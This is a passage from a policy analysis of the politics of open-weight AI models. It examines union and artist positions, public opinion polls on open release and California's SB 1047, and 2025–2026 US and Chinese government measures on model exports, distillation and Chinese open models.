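Openness could also change bargaining power, because a freelancer can run a local model without an employer's permission or subscription. Suppose an employee and a firm together produce work worth 100. Without a pay agreement, the employee could earn 40 alone and the firm could make 20 using AI. If they split the remaining 40 equally, the employee gets 60. If cheap models then raise the employee's solo income to 50 and the firm's solo profit to 40, only 10 is left to split, and her pay falls to 55 even though she could earn more alone. If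 her solo income had instead risen to 60 and the firm's profit to only 30, her pay would have risen to 65. So open models strengthen workers' bargaining position only if they improve workers' alternatives more than employers'.

A study summarised in *AI and jobs* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, demand on freelance marketplaces fell by 30% for writing jobs and 21% for software and web development, relative to manual-intensive work. Some freelancers adapted by offering services that complement AI. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that in fields such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices. Free local tools probably would not have reversed these losses, because clients and rival freelancers could download them too.

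### What unions asked for

The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, represents nearly 15 million workers. Its "Workers First Initiative on AI" sets out principles to protect workers' rights as employers adopt AI (Axios, *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, 2025). In November 2025 the federation wrote to members of the House of Representatives to oppose adding a ban on state AI rules to a defence bill. It warned that such a ban would strip communities of the power to protect workers and the public from harmful uses of AI (AFL-CIO, 2025).

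Several unions backed SB 1047, which would have made it riskier to publish the weights of the most capable models. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Their press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), names the service workers' union SEIU, the food and retail workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers, the California Federation of Labor Unions and SAG-AFTRA, which represents screen and voice performers. The sponsors wanted to show broad support, and the list doesn't show how hard any union worked for the bill.

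Unions seem to have given this support because they wanted duties for large AI companies in general, and one version of those duties happened to affect open release. Unions also supported SB 53, which dropped the ban on risky releases. They would have had reason to complain about that change if they had wanted limits on published weights in particular. Their support is therefore probably not a real exception to the prediction that unions would seldom take a position on open release.

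In the 2024 federal consultation on open weights, the closest thing to a labour position came from civil-rights groups. None of the four signatories to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024) was a union. The signatories thought published weights could help outsiders check hiring software for discrimination, and argued that employers who use open models to assess job applicants should face the same audits as those who use closed models. The open letter of July 2026 claimed that open weights would keep AI's economic benefits from becoming concentrated in a few hands. That argument might have appealed to unions, but none is among the 13 early signatories named in Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

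The unions named here have said a great deal about AI but little about model weights specifically, probably for practical reasons. Unions bargain with employers, and a contract clause that requires notice before a company automates a job, or limits how it monitors staff, applies equally to Claude and to a downloaded copy of Qwen. A fight over open release would also set big technology companies against start-ups, and most union members work for neither. European federations, many of which negotiate for whole industries under different laws, may see the matter differently.

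### Artists and voice actors

Artists have a more direct reason to care about weights. Anyone who downloads an image or voice model can fine-tune it on one illustrator's pictures or one actor's recordings. If a closed service imitates the actor, she can ask the company to block requests for her voice, but nobody can block those requests on every copy of a downloaded model.

Artists have already lost work to image generators. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* summarises research that found lower employment and earnings among freelance artists, including the most skilled, and a 17% fall in job postings for creating images. These losses cannot be attributed to open models alone, because Stable Diffusion, whose weights anyone could download, came out in 2022 within months of the closed generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

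Performers' campaigns have mostly concerned consent and training data. SAG-AFTRA supported two California bills that Newsom signed in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. In October 2026 it joined the musicians' union and both branches of the Writers Guild in a court brief against OpenAI (Phillips 2026, *Entertainment Unions Step Into OpenAI Copyright Infringement Case*). The unions asked the judge to reject OpenAI's argument that the "fair use" exception in American copyright law covers training on other people's work. The table compares what each of these efforts could do about a copy of a model that somebody has already downloaded.

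| Campaign | What it asks | Effect on a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2602 and AB 1836, described by SAG-AFTRA | Performers' informed consent before anyone uses their digital replicas, and protection for the dead | Covers replicas from any model, if the performer can find who made them |
| AB 412, backed by SAG-AFTRA | Developers must list the copyrighted works they trained on | None, but artists would know whom to sue |
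| Brief against OpenAI | No fair-use exception for training | None, but developers might have to pay for future training |

Most open-weight developers would find it hard to comply with AB 412, but open-source developers such as Ai2 would find it easy because they already publish their training data. Artists who want to know whether a model was trained on their work and the strictest advocates of open source both want developers to disclose training data, though the two groups rarely campaign together.

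SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 had little to do with AI imitation of performers. The union wrote to Newsom in September 2024, after the legislature had passed the bill. In a separate letter quoted by Government Technology, Hollywood artists warned of "grave threats" from AI that had once been science fiction, and said the bill was meant to protect everyone, not artists in particular.

The AI Alliance, which supports open models, replied that SB 1047 would burden open-source development, limit start-ups' access to advanced models and make people more reliant on proprietary systems. That answers the bill but offers little to a voice actor, who loses the same job whether the imitation comes from a free model or an expensive one. A better reply would be that rules like AB 2602 punish the person who misuses a voice without restricting the model, though such rules work much better against a film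 studio than against an anonymous account.

### Tech workers

Programmers are among the keenest users of open models, but the best evidence of harm to workers concerns junior programmers. Raymond and Dillon found that adopting firms also wanted more from experienced software engineers. New hires had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to hold a master's degree or doctorate. A free coding model can help an unemployed graduate build something to show employers, but it can also do some of the work that employers used to give graduates.

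Employees of closed-model labs stand to lose in another way, because many hold shares in their employer and free rivals reduce the value of those shares. This gives them a financial reason to favour limits on open models and to oppose rules that would cost their own company money. More than 120 employees of leading AI companies nevertheless supported SB 1047, according to the bill's sponsors. Those at OpenAI and Google publicly disagreed with their employers by doing so, while Anthropic's staff risked less because the company had called the bill good on balance. The supporters were a small, self-selected part of the workforce, and their support does not show whether they wanted to restrain open release or their own employers.

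## Opinion polls: what the public says about open release

Unions and artists can press their own case, but most other people will seldom speak up about published weights, if Olson's theory is right. Few pollsters have asked them about open release, and nearly all of those who did were working for the AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

### Polls that mentioned open release

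YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters online for the AI Policy Institute in early September 2023. The institute's press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, reports that 47% opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it. The other 30% took neither side. The release doesn't give the wording of the question. The institute says it avoided the word "weights", at a slight loss of precision, because most respondents probably wouldn't know it.

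In late June 2024 the institute asked 1,040 Americans about exports instead. TIME reported that 63% thought it should be illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries such as China, while 14% disagreed. The article suggested that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure for this. It described open source as releasing a model's source code and didn't mention weights.

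The following month the institute offered nearly 1,000 people a choice between more secure models that would protect against Chinese competition and less secure ones that might protect free speech. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024) reports that keeping advanced AI from China won by 43 points. Robertson took this as a sign that few voters share the right-wing argument that open-source AI protects free speech. But the question described the free-speech models as less secure. Another result supports Robertson's interpretation better, since only 31% of Trump voters agreed with JD Vance, then the vice-presidential candidate, that open source would cure political bias in AI.

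In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute polled 1,228 people about exports again. The full question, in *AIPI Toplines*, asked whether Congress should make it illegal to export powerful models to China and other potential adversaries. Respondents first read that terrorists could use such models for attacks. They also read that a ban would favour large companies and would be hard to enforce without threatening open-source models.

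The table gives percentages. Its third row comes from a poll about California's SB 1047.

| Date | Question | More open option | More restrictive option | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Support or oppose open sourcing powerful models | 23 | 47 | 30 |
| June 2024 | Make exports of powerful models to adversaries illegal | 14 | 63 | 23 |
| September 2024 (California) | Worry more about closed models' power, or about bad actors | 31 | 54 | 15 |
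| January 2025 | Make exports illegal, with arguments for and against | 15 | 63 | 23 |

People can support an export ban without supporting a ban on open release. Anyone in China can download published weights, so a strict export law would in effect forbid publication. But a government can exempt published weights, as the Biden administration did in its 2025 export rule. Respondents could not tell which kind of law the institute meant.

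All four polls were taken before Chinese developers overtook American ones in downloads, and before open models could complete a simulated attack on a company network. No pollster appears to have asked a representative sample of Americans in 2026 about open-weight models, or about American companies' use of Chinese ones, even while Washington was discussing a ban.

One poll question from June 2026 bears indirectly on open release. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. No developer can switch off downloaded copies, so a voter who meant this literally would have to oppose publishing the weights of those systems. The institute didn't mention that consequence, and respondents may have been thinking only of a switch in a data centre.

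### How much respondents know

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, found that 34% said they knew "just some" about AI and 19% said they knew hardly anything. Presumably far fewer people know what weights are. Many people asked about an unfamiliar subject answer anyway, using whatever the question brings to mind.

The 2023 result, 47% against and 23% in favour, could have come about even if informed people were evenly divided. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20 respondents in 100 had a settled view of open release, 10 for and 10 against. Of the other 80, suppose that 37 said no because "powerful AI" sounded dangerous, 13 said yes because "open" sounded good, and 30 declined to choose. The totals would match the published ones. The poll can't distinguish this case from one in which most voters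 had thought about open release and disliked it.

Offering a "not sure" option in a poll reveals some of the public's uncertainty. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults in which 89% wanted companies to publish their safety test results and 11% did not, leaving nobody undecided. In the same survey, 35% were unsure whether the government or the companies should have the final say on safety. When Verasight asked people whom they trusted more to judge a model's safety, the government or Anthropic, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion.

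A better method is to teach people about a proposal before asking their opinion. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) had 1,202 adults judge arguments for and against government tests of AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and healthcare. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against the tests convincing, but respondents were still more worried about unregulated AI. Nobody seems to have used this method to ask about open weights. Respondents would need to learn that a developer can't recall a published model, and that free models make AI cheaper.

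People can feel strongly about AI without having any view on whether model weights should be released. In the Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, one parent wrote that ChatGPT had turned a teenage daughter against her family, and dozens of other written comments were also hostile. The institute concluded that such feelings are hard to capture with multiple-choice answers. The feelings may still determine how a person answers a question about open release, in which case the question would measure dislike of AI in general.

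Weak answers can have real effects because governments use them. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that American policy documents on AI often cite surveys, and gives the British government's AI policy as another example of their influence.

### Rival polls on SB 1047

Both sides polled Californians about SB 1047 in 2024 and got very different results. David Binder Research ran the first poll below for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised the third.

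| Dates in 2024 | Sample | What respondents learned about the bill | Support, % | Oppose, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | 800 | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards | 77 | not stated |
| 9 July | 1,000 | Safety tests and liability, with arguments on both sides | 59 | 20 |
| 9–12 August | 1,005 | A new agency, fines for start-ups, companies leaving the state | 28 | 46 |
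| 13–14 September | 1,018 | Safety duties, with arguments on both sides | 62 | 25 |

The May wording in David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) included no objection to the bill. It gave examples of what the tests were meant to prevent, such as attacks on the power grid and biological weapons.

The Chamber's preferred poll had the opposite fault. Its question, printed in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), warned that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats", and didn't mention safety tests or any purpose for the law. Just before this question, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. The question was also misleading, because few small start-ups could afford to train a model large enough for the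 bill to cover.

The American Prospect obtained the wording and asked the Chamber and Wiener about it. The Chamber said the language came from the bill's section on penalties. Wiener called it a "manipulative push poll question", meaning one designed to create an opinion rather than measure it.

The AI Policy Institute found 65% support in early August and 70% near the end of the month, while the Chamber's poll between them found 28%, so a swing in public opinion doesn't explain the gap. Different panels of respondents might account for a few points of it, but not for about 40. Most people probably had no opinion until they read the question, so the wording of each poll did more than nudge an existing one.

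The institute's own results were also inconsistent. In its July poll, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that 74% supported requiring safety measures for advanced models and 59% supported the bill itself. Yet only 47% of the same people wanted their state representatives to vote for it, and the share who were unsure rose from 22% to 38%. Another of the bill's sponsors, Economic Security Project Action, polled the whole country. Its *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported that 80% of registered voters wanted Governor Newsom to sign the bill, though few people outside California had probably followed it.

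The AI Policy Institute's September poll is the fairest of the group. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, wrote it with Dean Ball, a researcher who opposed SB 1047. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it* reproduces the main question, which stated that the bill might concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, and that opponents considered open source essential for competition, innovation and safety research. Respondents still supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

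In the same poll, 54% said they worried more about bad actors using AI, and 31% said they worried more about power concentrating in big technology companies and closed models. This is the best evidence that Californians who had heard both arguments leaned towards limits, but it is indirect, since a voter could worry more about bad actors and still think that publishing weights does little to help them.

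### Safety rules and state laws in 2026

The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll asked about safety rules in several wordings (*AI Toplines*, 2026). Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% for government tests related to national security to 78% for compulsory safety standards when the alternative was no regulation. Opposition never exceeded 24%. These results are more reliable than the SB 1047 ones because many of the questions included an objection, although one organisation wrote all the questions.

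The 78% figure is weaker evidence of opinion on open models than it seems, because the alternative, which 8% chose, was labelled "no regulation". That option made users responsible for any illegal activity and gave developers no new duties. Databricks had asked for something similar in its 2024 consultation reply. A poll that asked whether the maker or the user should be responsible for an altered copy of a model might get a much closer result.

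The institute recruited its respondents from opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take online surveys. Pollsters adjust the results to match the electorate's age, education and past votes, but they can't correct for traits they don't measure, such as an unusual interest in technology. Polls that recruit at random find broadly similar attitudes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 65% in a survey of 1,330 adults in February and March.

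Answers about preemption depend more on wording. The polling company Morning Consult asked about it for two clients. In November 2025 the industry group TechNet (2025) reported that 69% of voters thought a single national standard was important so that start-ups could compete with bigger companies. In December the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, found that 57% wanted states to be able to pass their own AI laws and 24% wanted to prohibit states from doing so. Its question mentioned local needs as a reason to allow state laws and a patchwork of regulations as a reason to prohibit them.

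Many voters could give both answers without contradicting themselves. In the institute's June poll, 50% wanted states to regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% wanted states to set their own rules regardless of what Congress does, and 16% wanted to bar states from regulating. Annenberg's respondents preferred federal to state leadership by 52% to 15%, with 33% unsure. People seem to like a national law but don't want to cancel state laws before one exists. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that opposes preemption, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. That question was about trust, and voters may distrust the federal government but still think it should lead on AI regulation.

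Some pollsters word their questions in ways that make partisan answers almost certain. Demand Progress (2025), another campaign group, told Democrats that the preemption proposal came mainly from Donald Trump and some Republicans in Congress, then asked them about it.

### The race with China

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026 and found that 43% thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI (*What Americans think about the global AI race*, 2026). Another 34% called it somewhat important. But 36% believed China was more advanced in AI and only 12% believed the United States was, although American companies make the strongest models. A third weren't sure. People who think China is ahead may see less reason to keep American models from it.

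Mentioning China changes what people say about slowing AI down. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Bull 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A Politico poll in September raised the possibility of falling behind other countries, and respondents were split on whether to accept that risk, even though 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

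Answers also depend on how a poll words the choice. Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was riskier, limited regulation or strict government regulation that might let China lead. In that poll, 43% said limited regulation, 33% said strict regulation, and 23% were unsure. The word "careful" appeals to some people who dislike the idea of "strict government regulations."

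Small changes in wording can also look like a change in opinion. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute found that 52% of voters considered keeping powerful models from America's enemies more important than developers' freedom to innovate. In June 2026 the figure was 71%, but the institute had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the first option. Some voters may have changed their minds, but we can't tell how many from these polls.

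A voter who cares mainly about beating China could take any side on open release. Publishing American weights would help Chinese labs catch up, but it would also give other countries an alternative to Chinese models. Banning Chinese models in the United States would hurt their developers' reputation, but it would also make AI more expensive for American firms. Voters are clearer in their support for limits on chips. In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 66% backed and 13% opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act, on which both Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied.

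### Jobs, and who benefits

Worry about jobs has grown quickly. Quinnipiac found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. The share of workers concerned about their own jobs was smaller but also rose, from 21% to 30%. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May poll of 2,064 adults in which most expected job losses and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure proper use of AI.

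These fears don't translate into a position on weights, and pollsters haven't asked workers for one.

In its December 2025 poll, Tech Oversight asked who benefits most "when the President makes AI policies". Big Tech came first with 49%, followed by government agencies with 13%, consumers and families with 7%, workers with 6% and small businesses with 3%. The question measured opinion of the Trump administration, though advocates of open release might be tempted to quote the results. It also came straight after questions about whether technology companies had too much influence in Washington and whether the administration was too close to them.

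Verasight's figures are more relevant to the charge that closed-model labs want rules for their own benefit. In June 2026, 43% said the rules AI companies had proposed were mainly meant to help the companies, and 9% said they were mainly meant to protect the public. In the institute's 2023 poll, 68% said companies asking for strict safety controls were trying to do what was best for the public. The questions differ, and Verasight offered a "not sure" option, which a third of respondents chose. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that trust has fallen, which should help opponents of limits who accuse Anthropic of self-interest.

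### The CGTN survey

In July 2026, CGTN, China's state-run international broadcaster, posted a survey about open models and American restrictions on Chinese ones on its English, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian platforms. *CGTN-Umfrage* (2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that 4,717 people answered within 24 hours. About 90% agreed that the supposed threat from Chinese models had little to do with security and reflected an American wish to control AI, and 82% thought that limiting open models in the name of security would harm AI everywhere.

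These figures don't measure public opinion in any country. CGTN's visitors chose to take part, and people who follow a Chinese state broadcaster are more likely than others to share its views. The article doesn't report where they live or any adjustment to make them resemble a wider population. The statements also presented only one side of the argument.

A large sample doesn't correct for non-random selection. By the usual formula, 4,717 answers would have a margin of error of about 1 point, smaller than Pew's, but the formula assumes random selection. If 30% of all internet users agreed with a statement, and they were 20 times as likely as the rest to see the survey and answer it, the share of votes in agreement would be (0.3 × 20)/(0.3 × 20 + 0.7), or 90%, however many people voted.

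### Small-business owners, union households and heavy AI users

National polls rarely include enough small-business owners to study them separately. Morning Consult's sample of 1,800 for Tech Oversight included 167 self-employed people, the closest category it lists. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly 8 points, so the poll could detect only large differences between owners and everyone else. The British company Public First surveyed businesses about open-source AI, as Drummond notes, but did so for Meta, which had an interest in the result.

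The published results of these polls don't report union households separately either. Quinnipiac comes closest by comparing types of work. It found that 73% of blue-collar workers and 71% of white-collar workers expected fewer jobs, which is no real difference. Many union members, such as teachers and nurses, are not blue-collar workers, so even a large gap would have been weak evidence of what union members think.

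The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous AI, found that frequent AI users supported regulation but were more open than others to letting technology companies help guide it. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) reports that 54% of people who use AI at least weekly favoured data centres in their area, compared with 32% of all voters. In Quinnipiac's poll, people who said they knew a great deal about AI were both more excited and more worried than those who said they knew hardly anything. Half of the first group were very concerned, compared with 31% of the second.

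Working in the industry doesn't seem to make people much more likely to oppose limits. The AI Policy Institute's *California Voters, Including Tech Workers, Strongly Support AI Regulation Bill SB1047* reports that technology workers backed the bill by 64% to 17%, slightly more than other voters did, though the margin of error for this small group is probably larger than the difference. None of these polls separated people who run open models themselves from the much larger number who use ChatGPT, and only the first group would lose a tool if developers stopped releasing new weights.

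### Whether voters act on these views

People can support a rule in a poll without giving anything up. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute asked Californians how they would react if their state representative backed SB 1047. It would make no difference to 47%, while 38% would be more likely to vote for the representative and 16% more likely to vote against. The 38% may overstate the effect, because many of those respondents would probably have voted for the representative anyway. The institute acknowledged that year that AI mattered less to voters than other issues.

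Interest has grown since then. In June 2026, 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% think it essential or important for the 2028 presidential candidates to have a plan for regulating AI and protecting jobs. But neither pollster made people weigh AI against the cost of living or healthcare, as they must when they vote. A question that combines regulation with job protection also gets support from people who care about only one of them.

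Consumer behaviour is another reason for doubt. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025. The people who downloaded it may not be the ones who worry about China, so the downloads don't prove hypocrisy. But they suggest that a ban on Chinese models would meet more resistance if it took a popular free app off people's phones than if it stopped Airbnb from running Qwen on its servers.

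Politicians therefore have a good deal of freedom on open release. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 two weeks after the jointly written poll found 62% support for it. The groups that spent heavily on the 2026 midterms also seem to have judged the subject unlikely to win votes.

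## Government action in the United States and China

Few voters follow the subject, so officials in Washington and Beijing can largely choose their own policy on open models. As far as the public record shows, neither government has yet stopped a developer from publishing weights. Most of their actions between January 2025 and November 2026 affect closed models, the sale of technology abroad, or companies that use another country's open models. These are easier to control than files that anyone can copy, so the governments' actions reflect what they can enforce as well as whom they want to help.

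### American controls on closed models

The Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion in January 2025, days before it left office. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), the rule required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models to any country, but exempted models with published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. By August 2026 nothing had replaced it.

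The exemption would have given companies an incentive to release their models openly. A company would normally have needed a licence to install its best model on a foreign customer's servers, but not to release the same model to the whole world. The rule would therefore have burdened closed-model labs with business abroad and spared open-weight developers such as Meta. It also restricted chip sales, so Nvidia probably gained more from the rule's withdrawal than any lab did.

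In June 2026 the US government used export controls against a closed model that was already on sale. On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order asking American companies to submit new models for a voluntary 30-day test of their hacking ability before release. Anthropic then released Fable 5, a safer version of Mythos 5, without submitting it. According to *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, the Commerce Department responded by barring all foreign nationals from both models, including foreigners on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took the models offline, presumably because it could not sort its customers by nationality. The department lifted the controls after three weeks of talks.

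The episode hurt Anthropic and its customers and helped anyone selling a rival model. Developers of open models may have gained most in the long run, because customers learned that a government can switch off a closed model overnight. FDD argues that such "whiplash" has driven more American firms to Chinese models, though it gives no figures. The episode also counts against the idea that closed-model labs steer American policy on proliferation, since the harshest measure so far hit the lab that had increased its lobbying fastest.

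### The distillation advisory

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused China of stealing American labs' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department began raising the matter with other governments. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory about distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies the agencies accused. In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China wrote that major Chinese developers had collected American models' answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where a request comes from.

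An advisory carries no penalty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had talked of sanctions in July, but a Reuters story of 18 November, carried by The Jerusalem Post as *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, reports that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies over the issue. Such restrictions might achieve little. Z.AI is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts trade with it, yet Hugging Face, an American company, used a downloaded Z.AI model to investigate the attack on its own systems.

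OpenAI and Anthropic gained official support for a complaint that also serves their business. How much a crackdown would help them depends on how much Chinese labs owe to distillation. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, a successful crackdown would slow progress in the best open models, and firms like Airbnb would lose cheap upgrades. It would inconvenience Chinese labs somewhat and change little for anybody else if distillation is only one of several factors.

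### Steering American companies towards American models

Some officials and legislators would rather change which open models American companies choose. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill moving through Congress in early September that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. American publishers of weights, such as Amazon and Ai2, would benefit. Hosts would lose little, because they can sell access to a model from any country. Closed-model labs would gain if customers abandoned Chinese models, but not if those customers moved to a free American one, so the labs would be unlikely to seek this policy for their own profit.

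In November three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The aim was to discourage use of these models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Such a rule would hurt consumer brands the most and matter less to businesses with few public-facing products. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that its few Chinese ones run only through approved American providers, so it evidently expected the subject to embarrass it. Companies that bought software without knowing which model it was built on, as Cursor's customers did, would find the rule hard to follow. Customers who worry about Chinese models would learn which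 ones a company uses, but not whether those models had caused any harm.

The title of the committees' report, House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), leaves no doubt about the chairmen's opinion. Yet none of the five headings in its recommendations is a ban. The headings also show which groups the chairmen had in mind:

| Recommendation | Approximate length, pages | Main beneficiaries | Who would bear the cost |
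|---|---|---|---|
| Build the American alternative | 1 | American open-weight developers | Whoever pays for it |
| Know what is running | 3 | Security officials and customers | Companies that use Chinese models |
| Share threat information and strengthen defences | 5 | Banks and other likely targets of attack | Government and the companies that take part |
| Impose costs on illicit extraction | 1 | Closed-model labs | Chinese developers |
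| Set durable rules and work with allies | 1 | Depends on the rules | Depends on the rules |

The classification of winners and losers in this table is inferred from the headings and the committees' findings. The longest part concerns possible victims of misuse, a group that lawmakers would neglect according to Olson's theory. The committees covered them by treating attacks as a national security issue, which gives legislators a reason to act even if no victim has lobbied them.

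The committees found that Chinese developers sell at a loss with help from state funds, so building an American alternative will be expensive. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans asked the president to back low-cost American models. To match Chinese prices for long, an American developer would need similar help or another product that its cheap models help sell.

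These measures divide models more by nationality than by openness. American officials have mostly tried to replace Chinese open models with American ones, although the theory suggests that a leading country would guard its models. One reason may be that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights, as Cheung and Wang note.

### Why a country short of chips gives models away

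A shortage of chips could give China a reason to guard the models it trains. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power, which put it two years behind. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, while their Chinese equivalents invested less than $40 billion in total.

A shortage of chips, however, makes it harder to earn money from a closed model, because a lab that sells access has to run every customer's requests on its own or rented machines. If the lab publishes the weights, foreign customers supply the chips, and foreign programmers may improve the model without pay. Cheung and Wang, who write for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argue that Beijing uses this outside work to partly offset American chip controls.

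Free weights also help Chinese chip makers. Nvidia's advantage comes partly from CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run models on its chips. When a developer publishes a model, Huawei's engineers can adapt their chips and software to it directly. Liang claims that Chinese products are quickly eroding Nvidia's software advantage, but says it still takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's. Programmers have made far fewer changes to llama.cpp's code for Huawei's chips than for Nvidia's, which suggests that Huawei is still far behind, at least outside China.

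Another motive is influence abroad, which Chinese officials and scholars discuss openly. The August 2025 "AI+" plan from the State Council, China's cabinet, called for helping developing countries strengthen their AI capabilities. The State Council also directed the construction of an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In July 2026, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Its main offer to poorer members is access to models. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will also come to accept the technical standards and rules that come with them, a process the American committees describe as dependence.

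At the World AI Conference that month, President Xi Jinping urged his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that Xi also warned in the speech that AI was advancing at a staggering speed, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep it secure. Xinhua, the state news agency, published *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) two days after Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights. The article repeats only the optimistic part of Xi's message. It credits Chinese models with breaking a Western oligopoly and puts their worldwide downloads at more than 10 billion. That total presumably includes the automatic downloads that researchers at Hugging Face filter out.

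Open weights also suit the Chinese state's needs. A ministry, bank or army unit can run a downloaded model offline on secret data, and nobody can cut off its access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in the country but leave the user dependent on the model's owner. The three-week control on Anthropic's models, which barred foreigners everywhere from using them, must have strengthened the case for holding one's own copy.

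The Chinese government has let companies choose whether to publish their models rather than ordering them to do so. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.AI, said the company's main model was closed in 2024 and that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed its leaders' minds. They saw that a free model could make a company famous and bring paying customers, while Americans would not accept a closed service from China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, still keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen 3 Max. Chinese media reported a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026 between engineers who favoured full release and managers who were more concerned about sales. Companies that expect to earn more from a closed model thus keep it closed, much as economic theory predicts.

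### The July talks

On 7 July 2026, ten days before Xi's speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had discussed new limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The ministry was considering light licensing for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones, whether open or closed. The options included restricting foreigners' access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and barring public release. Officials also discussed harsher criminal penalties for distilling Chinese models. In talks the same month, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the Reuters story about Chinese labs' use of American models.

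The idea of sorting models into tiers had come partly from legal scholars. At a Supreme People's Court discussion in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that developers only file paperwork for basic models, undergo a security assessment for advanced ones, and in principle not publish those that bear on national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wanted a list of models that no one may publish, such as those whose weights could help make biological weapons.

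Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, three weeks after the report of the talks. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, had written that he was surprised Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model.

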